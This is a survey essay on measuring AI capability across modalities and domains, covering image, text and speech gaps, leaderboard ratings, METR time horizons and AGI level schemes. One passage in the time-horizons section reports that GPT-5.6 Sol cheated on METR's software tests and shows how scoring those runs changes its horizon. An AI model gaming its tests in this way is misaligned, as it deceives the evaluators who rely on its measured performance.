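*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,887 problems in mathematics, science, graph algorithms and chess, each with one image version and at least one text version. Claude 3 Opus scored 28.7 points lower with images than with text, GPT-4 Turbo 18.7 points lower and Gemini 1.0 Pro 14.9 points lower. These gaps use the text version that worked best, but a model can do worse with another text version than with the image. GPT-4 Turbo correctly named the winner of a chess game 86% of the time from a list of the moves, 54% from a picture of the final board and 50% from a one-line code for the final position.

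*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) used only subjects where specialists already have standard notations in both text and images: chess, chemistry, music and graph theory (the study of networks). A molecule, for example, can be drawn as a structural diagram or written as a string of letters and symbols. Across 3,200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 scored 80% with text and 63% with images. It gave the same answer to both versions of a question 63% of the time. Two unrelated test-takers with those accuracies would agree about 53% of the time if all the questions were equally hard, so GPT-5's answer to the text version is a surprisingly weak predictor of its answer to the image version.

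In *TokenSwap* (2026), Hua, Bishop and colleagues replaced individual words with pictures in 1,516 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. All 42 models they tested did worse with the pictures, by 19.6 points on average. Gemini 3 Flash lost the least, at 4.2 points, but the researchers had kept only questions that an older Gemini model could answer. When they used GPT-5 mini to select the questions instead, Gemini 3 Flash's loss rose to 7.7 points. The nine models in this check stayed in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of any one model's loss.

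A small gap between a model's text and image scores on one benchmark doesn't seem to predict a small gap on another. Among eight models that took both SEAM and TokenSwap's test, text scores correlated at 0.81 between the two tests and image scores at 0.91, but the gaps correlated at −0.03. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results provide no evidence for a general "modality gap" that we could measure once per model and then subtract.

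The largest gaps are on abstract puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025) tested models on 480 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The text version replaces each color with a number. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles as text but only 6% as images. When it could run Python code, it solved 76% as text and 29% as images. People solved 73% as images and weren't tested on the text version, but *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) points out that such puzzles are far harder for people as rows of numbers, the format in which o3 did better.

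### Has the gap narrowed?

The best evidence on whether the gap between modalities is shrinking comes from comparing old and new models on the same test, and the results conflict. On TokenSwap's test, the gap shrank from 22.0 points for GPT-4o to 8.5 for GPT-5.2. On SEAM, it grew from 10.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 24.9 for Claude Opus 4.1, because the newer model was much better with text but hardly better with images. SEAM's published results stop in August 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

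*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) and *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) also tested 2026 models, using whole questions rendered as images of printed text. The table combines some of their results with TokenSwap's.

| Model | Test | Text score | Image score | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU, printed text | 92.3% | 90.9% | 1.2 times |
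| GPT-5.2 | MMLU, pictures for words | 97.2% | 88.7% | 4.0 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MMLU, pictures for words | 98.4% | 92.6% | 4.6 times |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | MATH-500, printed text | 95.9% | 93.8% | 1.5 times |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPQA Diamond, printed text | 82.0% | 77.8% | 1.2 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | GPQA Diamond, printed text | 76.1% | 66.0% | 1.4 times |

Most of these gaps are smaller than the 2024 gaps of 15 to 29 points, but the tests are different. Also, a model that scores 98% with text can make several times as many errors with images and lose only a few points.

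Even when tests present the same content in each modality, their units aren't equal, so which gap looks larger also depends on the choice of scale. Lau and colleagues find a larger gap on GPQA Diamond, the harder test, where their three recent models lost 7.5 points on average when questions were shown as images, compared with 2.5 on the mathematics test MATH-500. Measured in odds, the gap is larger on MATH-500 for all three models. For example, switching to images divides Gemini 3.6 Flash's odds of success by 1.3 on GPQA Diamond and by 1.5 on MATH-500.

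### Why a model does worse with images

A model may do worse on the image version of a problem because it fails to perceive what is in the picture, or because it perceives the picture correctly but reasons about it less well than it would with text. Converting the problem from one format to the other may also add or remove information, making the two versions different questions. Researchers separate these causes by adding a version between the text and the image.

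For printed text, they can have the model transcribe the image and then answer from its own transcript. Lau and colleagues split the gap like this:

text − image = (text − transcript) + (transcript − image)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost in reading the image, and the second is the accuracy lost in reasoning from the image instead of from text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, scored 50.9% on MATH-500 when given the problems as text, 52.9% from its own transcripts of the images and 39.9% from the images themselves. It therefore lost no accuracy in reading (−2.0 points) but lost 13.0 points in reasoning from the image.

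Lau and colleagues also report that when the larger Qwen3-VL-8B answered an image question wrongly, it had transcribed the question correctly 92% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 97% of all questions correctly. It failed 27% of the questions it transcribed correctly and 69% of the rest, so misreading did hurt accuracy, but it was rare. Many of the other errors were probably on problems it would also have failed as text.

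Sun and colleagues found a more specific reason for the loss. On grade-school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94% with text, 95% with its own transcripts of the images and 31% with the images themselves. Across the tests, its responses averaged 618 characters with text but 32 with images, so with images it mostly answered without working through the problem. When the researchers trained it on images paired with its own written solutions from the text version, its image score rose to 93%. The low image score was therefore a poor measure of whether the model could solve the problems. GPT-5.2 scored 96% with text and 97% with images.

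Pictures of objects and shapes give different results from pictures of text. Wang and colleagues had models describe each image in a puzzle separately, so that no description could reveal the rule connecting the images, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions. This raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20% on one set of puzzles. On another set, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 scored 22% without descriptions, 35% with its own and 83% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%. Most of LLaVA's difficulty was apparently in seeing the images.

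Hua and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with two controls. Adding blank white images to the text questions changed scores by at most one point, so longer input didn't cause the gap. They then replaced words with images of the same printed words. For seven of nine models, this accounted for only 5% to 28% of the gap, and the rest appeared with natural pictures. These results are compatible with those of Lau and Sun. Recent models usually read clean printed text well, so the remaining difficulty with it is mostly reasoning, while recognizing objects is still a large part of the difficulty with natural pictures.

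Conversion can change a question in either direction:

- **Descriptions can add reasoning.** Fu and colleagues first used GPT-4 to describe science diagrams, but its descriptions often included reasoning and outside knowledge, so one of the researchers wrote them by hand. GPT-4o's descriptions may have helped LLaVA in the same way.
- **Codes can add patterns.** In one of Beger's text puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted shapes by the numbers that stood for their colors. The numbers were arbitrary, and the images contain no such order.
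- **Transcripts can lose structure.** Sun and colleagues found that several models scored zero on programming problems after transcribing them, probably because the transcripts lost the indentation.
- **Pictures can be ambiguous.** Two people who chose from four options identified about 90% of a sample of TokenSwap's pictures. With 4.6 pictures per question, about a third of the questions would contain a picture that a person misidentifies if such errors were spread evenly. In fact they clustered in specialist subjects.

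When a model reads text in an image, its accuracy depends on how the text looks, even if the words are the same. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 47 points, with handwriting the worst. A result from one style of image therefore may not hold for another.

The answer format can also hide a model's ability. When given the puzzles as images and access to Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of Beger's puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%. It sometimes understood the puzzle but still failed, for example by getting the grid size wrong.

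### Spoken questions

The largest gaps between text and speech come from comparisons of different models. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) rewrote text benchmarks for speech and found that GPT-5 solved 74.8% of competition mathematics problems in text, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime solved 6.1%. The voice model must also start speaking almost at once, and the researchers say they can't isolate the effect of modality. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap on 278 tasks that agents complete through conversation. GPT-5 completed 85% in text, and voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio.

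Voice agents have improved quickly since then, and *DuplexWorld* (2026) calls those of August 2026 far more capable. GPT-Realtime-2, the leading system in June, scored 77.2% on Artificial Analysis's speech index (2026). We can't compare that figure with a text score, because a third of it measures how well the system handles the flow of conversation, which text tests don't cover.

Tests that compare the same model across modalities find smaller gaps, which grow when the questions require more reasoning. According to *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), the average gap between text and speech for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was 3.1% on easier benchmarks and 19.7% on harder ones.

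Even testing the same model in text and speech can miss some of the performance lost by adding speech. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) compared speech models with the text models they were built from and found a 25% drop. About 9 points of the drop came from the speech training, which had made the models worse even with text. The other 16 came from switching to spoken input. Testing only the finished speech models in both forms would have missed those 9 points.

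*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested what speech models gain from hearing audio by comparing two of them with pipelines that transcribe the audio and pass the text to the same language model. One speech model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its pipeline. The models retained information about tone of voice but did not use it. A transcript also doesn't always have the same content as the audio. It is enough for an arithmetic problem, but it may omit the tone needed to tell whether a speaker is being sarcastic.

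These same-model results come from small open models, so they can't show how much worse the leading voice systems of late 2026 perform with speech than with text.

### Questions that suffer more than others

Schools faced a similar problem when they moved tests from paper to computers. Scrolling through a long passage or typing a fraction can make a question harder even when the words are identical. A change in scores caused by the form of a test rather than its content is called a mode effect. Testers can check for one by randomly assigning pupils to the paper or computer version. If the computer group averages two points lower, testers can add two points to its scores, but this is fair only if the effect is similar across pupils.

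Differential item functioning (DIF) means that a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Testers detect it by comparing people with the same total score. Suppose that, among pupils who scored 30 out of 40, 80% of those who took the test on paper and 60% of those who took it on a computer answered a graph-drawing question correctly. The odds of success are 4 to 1 on paper and 1.5 to 1 on a computer, a ratio of about 2.7. If the ratio is similar at other total scores, the question shows DIF.

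This method can't detect an effect that is the same for every question. If using a computer made every question harder by the same amount, a pupil who got 30 on a computer would be more able than one who got 30 on paper, but no single question would stand out. With AI models we can see both this kind of effect and effects on particular questions, because the same model can take both versions. The table applies the idea to SEAM's results, treating each subject like a question. The ratio is the odds of success with text divided by the odds with images, so a ratio above 1 means images were harder.

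| Subject | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, images | Ratio | Claude Opus 4.1, text | Claude Opus 4.1, images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% | 0.8 | 80.6% | 71.8% | 1.6 |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% | 3.2 | 94.5% | 85.1% | 3.0 |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% | 8.0 | 58.1% | 34.8% | 2.6 |
| Graph theory | 79.1% | 68.4% | 1.7 | 97.4% | 39.4% | 58 |

GPT-5 was roughly as capable with images as with text on these chess questions, where it scored slightly higher with images, but it did far worse with images on the music questions. (Guessing earns 25%, so the ratios for music probably understate the loss.) Images therefore don't make every task harder by the same proportion, and no single correction could turn GPT-5's text scores into image scores. The pattern also differs between the models, with Claude losing by far the most in graph theory, so the link between text and image scores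 fails population invariance as well.

### Ratings from separate leaderboards

Some leaderboards rank models by people's preferences. A voter sees two anonymous answers to the same request and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In a common version, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

where RA and RB are their ratings. As in IRT, only differences matter, so the site sets the overall level by convention.

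Suppose three models compete on a text leaderboard and a vision leaderboard, where people ask about photographs. In text, A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, so each gap is 100 rating points. In vision, A beats B 76% of the time, a gap of 200 points, and B and C are tied. Both leaderboards set the average rating to 1,000.

| Model | Text rating | Vision rating | Vision rating with an average of 1,300 |
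|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 1,133 | 1,433 |
| B | 1,000 | 933 | 1,233 |
| C | 900 | 933 | 1,233 |

C's rating is 33 points higher in vision than in text, but this doesn't show that C is better at vision. All three models might be worse at vision, with C's performance dropping the least. If the vision site had set the average rating to 1,300, its predictions about votes would be the same, but B would also appear better at vision than at text.

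Ratings are comparable only if a chain of votes connects every pair of competitors, and no vote here compares a text answer with a vision answer. The same three models appear on both leaderboards, but using them to connect the two would mean assuming that they are, on average, equally capable in text and vision, which is what we wanted to find out. We can say that A leads B by more in vision than in text, but even that may reflect the requests, because votes are nearly random and differences small when requests are easy enough for both models to handle well.

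A site could connect the two leaderboards by giving models the same problem as text and as an image, then having people vote between an answer to each version. This wouldn't work for an image-generation leaderboard, because a voter choosing between an essay and a picture can say which she prefers, but not which required more capability.

### Tasks with no text version

Image generation and robot control have no equivalent text version for comparison. A model can describe a picture or write a plan for a robot, but these tasks don't test whether it can draw the picture or make the robot grip a cup. They can still help explain a failure. If a model writes a good plan but the robot drops the cup, the planning probably wasn't the problem. But these text tasks can't show that a drawing score and a text score represent equal capability.

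Tasks in different modalities can differ in how reliably they are scored as well as in how hard they are, even when the grading method is the same. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) grades model-generated images, audio and video against written criteria. An AI judge using those criteria agreed with people on 66.5% of judgments about images and 74.4% of judgments about video.

Battery scaling is the strongest statistical link left for these tasks, and it requires one reference population that takes every test. Evaluators can find such a population for text and image generation because some models do both. Many robot controllers can't take a text exam, so matching their ranks to those of language models would only be moderation, a weaker link that uses a different group for each test.

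## Can the time a task takes a person serve as a common unit?

A robot controller and a language model may have no test in common, but people can do the tasks of both, and we can time them. METR's time horizon uses these times to measure AI capability. This gives a two-hour horizon in programming and a two-hour horizon in biology the same unit, but whether they represent the same level of capability depends on how well human time predicts what is hard for an AI, and on who is timed.

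### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software and AI research. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies.

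METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this with the same logistic curve as item response theory, but puts human time where that theory has an estimated difficulty:

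P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Doubling t divides the odds of success by e^β.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's tasks. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) is 1.2 and the model has a 77% chance of success. On an eight-hour task its chance is 23%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below two hours, or about 24 minutes.

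A model's horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI spends on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon can also have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even in software, the time a task takes a person leaves much of its difficulty unexplained.

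### What hours offer that percentages don't

Removing the hardest tasks from a benchmark raises a model's percentage score but should barely change its time horizon, because the remaining tasks still lie on the same curve. Ratios of hours are also meaningful, unlike ratios of index points.

A bigger advantage is that the measure of difficulty comes from people instead of other AI models. If every model were bad at biology, their time horizons there would be short, but the Epoch Capabilities Index wouldn't reveal the weakness. Time horizons can also show models improving faster in one domain than in another, which Epoch's domain scores can't.

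### The first test in other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, using scores others had published. It also covered Tesla's self-driving system, using a different calculation.

| Domain | Source of human times | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research (METR's own tasks) | Timed professionals for most tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
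| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Average of two experts' times | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics (MATH, Mock AIME) | A METR researcher's own attempts, and estimates from the exam's time limit | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | The same researcher's rule of thumb | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
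| Visual computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | Recordings of people doing the tasks | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Distance at an assumed speed | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos (Video-MME) | Length of the video | none | none |

METR concluded that its software results were not an outlier. Computer use was about two years behind software but improving at a similar rate. OSWorld, in which agents operate a computer from screenshots, found inaccurate mouse clicks in over 75% of sampled failures, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Inaccurate clicks may not explain the low scores on WebArena, though, where agents can read a page's underlying code.

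The figure for driving is a different kind of quantity. METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. If a car fails at a constant rate and averages 60 minutes between takeovers, it has a 50% chance of failing within 42 minutes. A longer drive gives it more chances to fail, but the second hour needn't be harder than the first.

The human times are the weakest part of the comparison. For MATH, one METR researcher attempted 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his own practice for job interviews. METR calls each benchmark's result fairly noisy and relies on the overall pattern, which is reasonable because the pattern is so coarse. But the table can't show that a model is exactly as capable at contest mathematics as at science questions.

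The range is wider outside these benchmarks. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives the opposite example of AI systems quickly finding information in texts that most people would need days to read.

### Horizons in 2026

METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. On the new suite, the best models' horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that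 only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

A model's measured time horizon can also depend on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World reports that Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if the cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

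*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new METR results from a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The same update included tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long horizon on software tasks that a computer can check therefore doesn't carry over to all of an AI researcher's other work.

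Cybersecurity now has several estimates. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found a horizon of only 6 minutes in mid-2025, compared with around 100 minutes for software. But he based human times mainly on how quickly the first team solved each puzzle in a competition. Peters accepts that this could explain much of the gap, since the fastest team takes less time than a typical expert.

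In 2026 the firm Lyptus Research did a similar study with ten professional security experts. It found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of about three hours, and that AI models' horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6's horizon is therefore about four times as long on METR's software tasks as on Lyptus's cybersecurity tasks.

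That ratio may reflect the tests as much as the model. Lyptus allowed two million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, and a larger allowance can raise the success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how much the allowance matters. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated in February 2026 that cyber horizons at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, because its longest task takes a person only 12 hours.

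### Does human time predict difficulty?

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model, which is what the slope β measures. The table shows three models with the same two-hour horizon but different slopes.

| Slope β | Fall in odds per doubling of task length | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 times | 68% | 32% | 2.6 minutes |
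| 0.6 | 1.8 times | 86% | 14% | 24 minutes |
| 1.2 | 3.3 times | 97% | 3% | 54 minutes |

With a slope of 0.25, a model's success rate falls only from 68% to 32% when a task takes people 64 times as long, so human time is a weak predictor of which tasks the model can do. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models on it have a slope below 0.25.

Time works least well as a common unit on Video-MME, which tests models with questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Taking one minute and 45 minutes as typical lengths, the slope is about 0.14. Extending the curve puts the 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, which would give this 2024 model a video horizon of over 16 hours. It would be absurd to conclude that the model was far better at watching videos than the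 best models of mid-2025 were at programming.

A question may concern only a few seconds of a long film, so irrelevant footage could hide a link between video length and difficulty. METR checked this with CG-Bench, whose makers marked the parts of each video that a viewer needs to answer each question. GPT-4o mini's success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of that footage, and the 95% interval included zero. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the problem in the way that a longer programming task does.

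Price doesn't work as a common unit either. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with real payments, and a job's price should reflect the hours it takes. But OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive jobs, and one of the SWE-Lancer paper's main authors still didn't know why in January 2026.

Both failures involve proxies for human time more than human time itself. Video length is a poor guide to how long a question takes, because a viewer can skip ahead, and the price of a job is only a proxy for hours. METR thinks measured human times might predict difficulty better on the video benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is a more direct problem for the method, because its times come from experts. The relationship between human time and difficulty held there for GPT-4 Turbo but was weak for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about as well on the long questions as on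 the short ones.

Even where human time strongly predicts difficulty for AI, the relationship may not be a straight line. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's software results using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If horizons in biology and programming each double three times in a year, the gains could still be very unequal.

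### When the slope is a guess

For some benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall percentage. One number can't determine both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average from its own tasks.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark where every task takes a person 30 minutes. Assuming a slope of 0.6, its horizon is 2.5 hours. If the true slope is 1.2, the horizon is 67 minutes, and if it is 0.3, more than 12 hours. At a score of 50%, the horizon would be 30 minutes whatever the slope. The error from assuming the wrong slope grows as the score moves away from 50%.

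METR tested the shortcut on benchmarks where it could estimate the slope properly. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut usually changed the horizons by less than 25%. On LiveCodeBench, the true slope is much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a high score.

The finding that horizons are short in computer use holds up fairly well despite this problem. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives a median human time on OSWorld of about 112 seconds and a best AI score, when it was written, of a little over 40%. If we treat every task as taking 112 seconds, slopes from 0.3 to 1.2 give horizons of 44 to 89 seconds, far below the horizons for software.

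### Whose hours?

METR gave some real problems from its own software projects to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. A model's time horizon on such work could therefore be several hours if based on the contractors' times, but an hour or less if based on the maintainers' times.

METR replies that its tasks are self-contained, so neither the person nor the AI has background that the other lacks. It advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, and it considers consistency more important than which people are chosen. That is a good answer within software, but there is little consistency between domains so far, because the times come from contractors in METR's suite, the winning team in Peters's data, and one researcher in LiveCodeBench.

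Many of the human task times are estimates. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's March 2026 analysis found that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for such errors might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

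METR replies that the trend matters most, and that random errors hardly affect it because the tasks vary so widely in length. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this, as doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

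If the human times for biology tasks are all three times too long, the biology time horizon is also three times too long, but its doubling time is still correct. Such an error doesn't affect a comparison of how fast two domains are advancing, as long as it is the same for short and long tasks. It does distort a comparison of how capable a model is in each domain.

### Real work and higher reliability

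Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and much real work has neither. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated these tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. METR doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is a constant factor, let alone whether it is the same in every domain. Developers can train models directly on anything that a computer can grade, which probably favors programming and mathematics over fields such as management or nursing.

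A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. In the original study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. METR replies that the two have grown at about the same rate, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. It can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty.

Similar growth in horizons isn't enough to compare domains, because horizons also depend on the slope of the fitted curve. The models in the slope table have equal horizons at 50%, but at 80% the model with the steepest curve has a horizon about 20 times as long as the one with the shallowest. The slope can also distort the 50% figure. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though the model would have done strictly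 better. Fewer failures on easy tasks make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR predicted unseen results best when it gave all models the same slope, which avoids this problem within one suite but doesn't justify using that slope in another domain.

### What equal horizons mean

Suppose a model has a four-hour horizon in both biology and programming. To call it equally capable in both, we would have to know that four hours of a biologist's work is as hard for an AI as four hours of a programmer's. We can't use Nguyen and Fithian's conversion from time to difficulty to check this, because it covers only software. A separate analysis of biology tasks would produce its own scale, which we would still have to link to theirs.

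Labor is closer to what the horizon measures. METR's January note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. By that definition the two horizons are equal, provided that comparable people set the times. But the labor the model saves also depends on how long it takes to check each attempt. Trying the model first is clearly worthwhile for a programmer who can check the result in five minutes by running it, but an even chance of saving four hours is worth little to a biologist who needs a week in the laboratory to find out whether a plan works.

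The unit may also become less meaningful as tasks get longer. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Cotra, who works at METR, wonders whether the concept starts to break down for tasks that take several weeks. A one-hour task is nearly impossible to divide, but a long project can often be divided among several people, and how easily may differ between fields.

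So an equal horizon means only that the tasks in the two suites take people equal time, not that capability or labor saved is equal. Large differences are still informative. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, which is more than the 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers can explain, so agents could replace only much shorter pieces of computer work in 2025. But the fourfold difference between Opus 4.6's horizons in software and cybersecurity is small enough that a different token limit or group of experts might remove it.

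## Can levels be compared by how many people reach them?

Two tasks can each take a specialist four hours even though thousands of people could do one and only a handful could do the other. Time horizons don't measure this difference. Some evaluators base their scales on it instead, putting two problems at the same level if equally few people can solve them. To use such a scale, evaluators have to choose which people to count and estimate success rates for problems that almost nobody can solve.

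### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a well-known scheme of this kind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as broadly capable as a person.) A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The "Emerging" level, below these, is for systems that equal or slightly beat an unskilled person.

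Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so the comparison group changes with the task. For English writing, it is people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose half of all adults can write a clear letter and one in 1,000 can program an industrial robot. A system rated Expert at letter writing matches the top tenth of the first group, or one adult in 20, while one rated Expert at robot programming matches the top tenth of the second, or one adult in 10,000. Reaching Expert is 500 times as rare among adults in robot programming as in letter writing.

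These percentiles are useful for judging whether a system could compete with the people who already do a job. They don't show that the top tenth of one trade is as able as the top tenth of another, because each trade selects and trains its members differently. Battery scaling avoids this problem by using the same population for every test.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same human standard in every domain. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains include mathematics, working memory, hearing and speed. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

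Ten points in mathematics and ten in hearing both mean the level of a well-educated adult, but partial scores, such as five points in each, have no shared meaning because they depend on how the test makers divided the marks. A model that is far better at mathematics than any educated adult still gets only ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the domains equally, to give priority to breadth.

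Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for its speed while unable to store any new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that averaging lets great strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. For example, a model that scores 50% in every domain gets the same total as one that scores 100% in five domains and zero in the rest.

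But the definition itself requires no averaging. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads it as requiring parity in every domain, so the AI systems tested in 2025 fail because of their weak domains, regardless of their total scores. We can reach that verdict without knowing how many points in mathematics equal one in memory, but we need to know this to say that one uneven model is closer to AGI than another.

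### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the questions instead of the test-takers. Its method, ADeLe, rates every question from level 0 (no demand) to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand, including 11 cognitive ones, such as logical reasoning and attention, and five areas of knowledge. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble moved while she was away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

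The last two demands, atypicality and volume, capture what makes a question harder without requiring more of any of these abilities. Atypicality is low for questions that a model has probably seen in training. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to answer. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, have a higher volume than one addition but the same quantitative demand.

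GPT-4o applied the written rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample, and the consensus they reached correlated with GPT-4o's ratings at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the demand.

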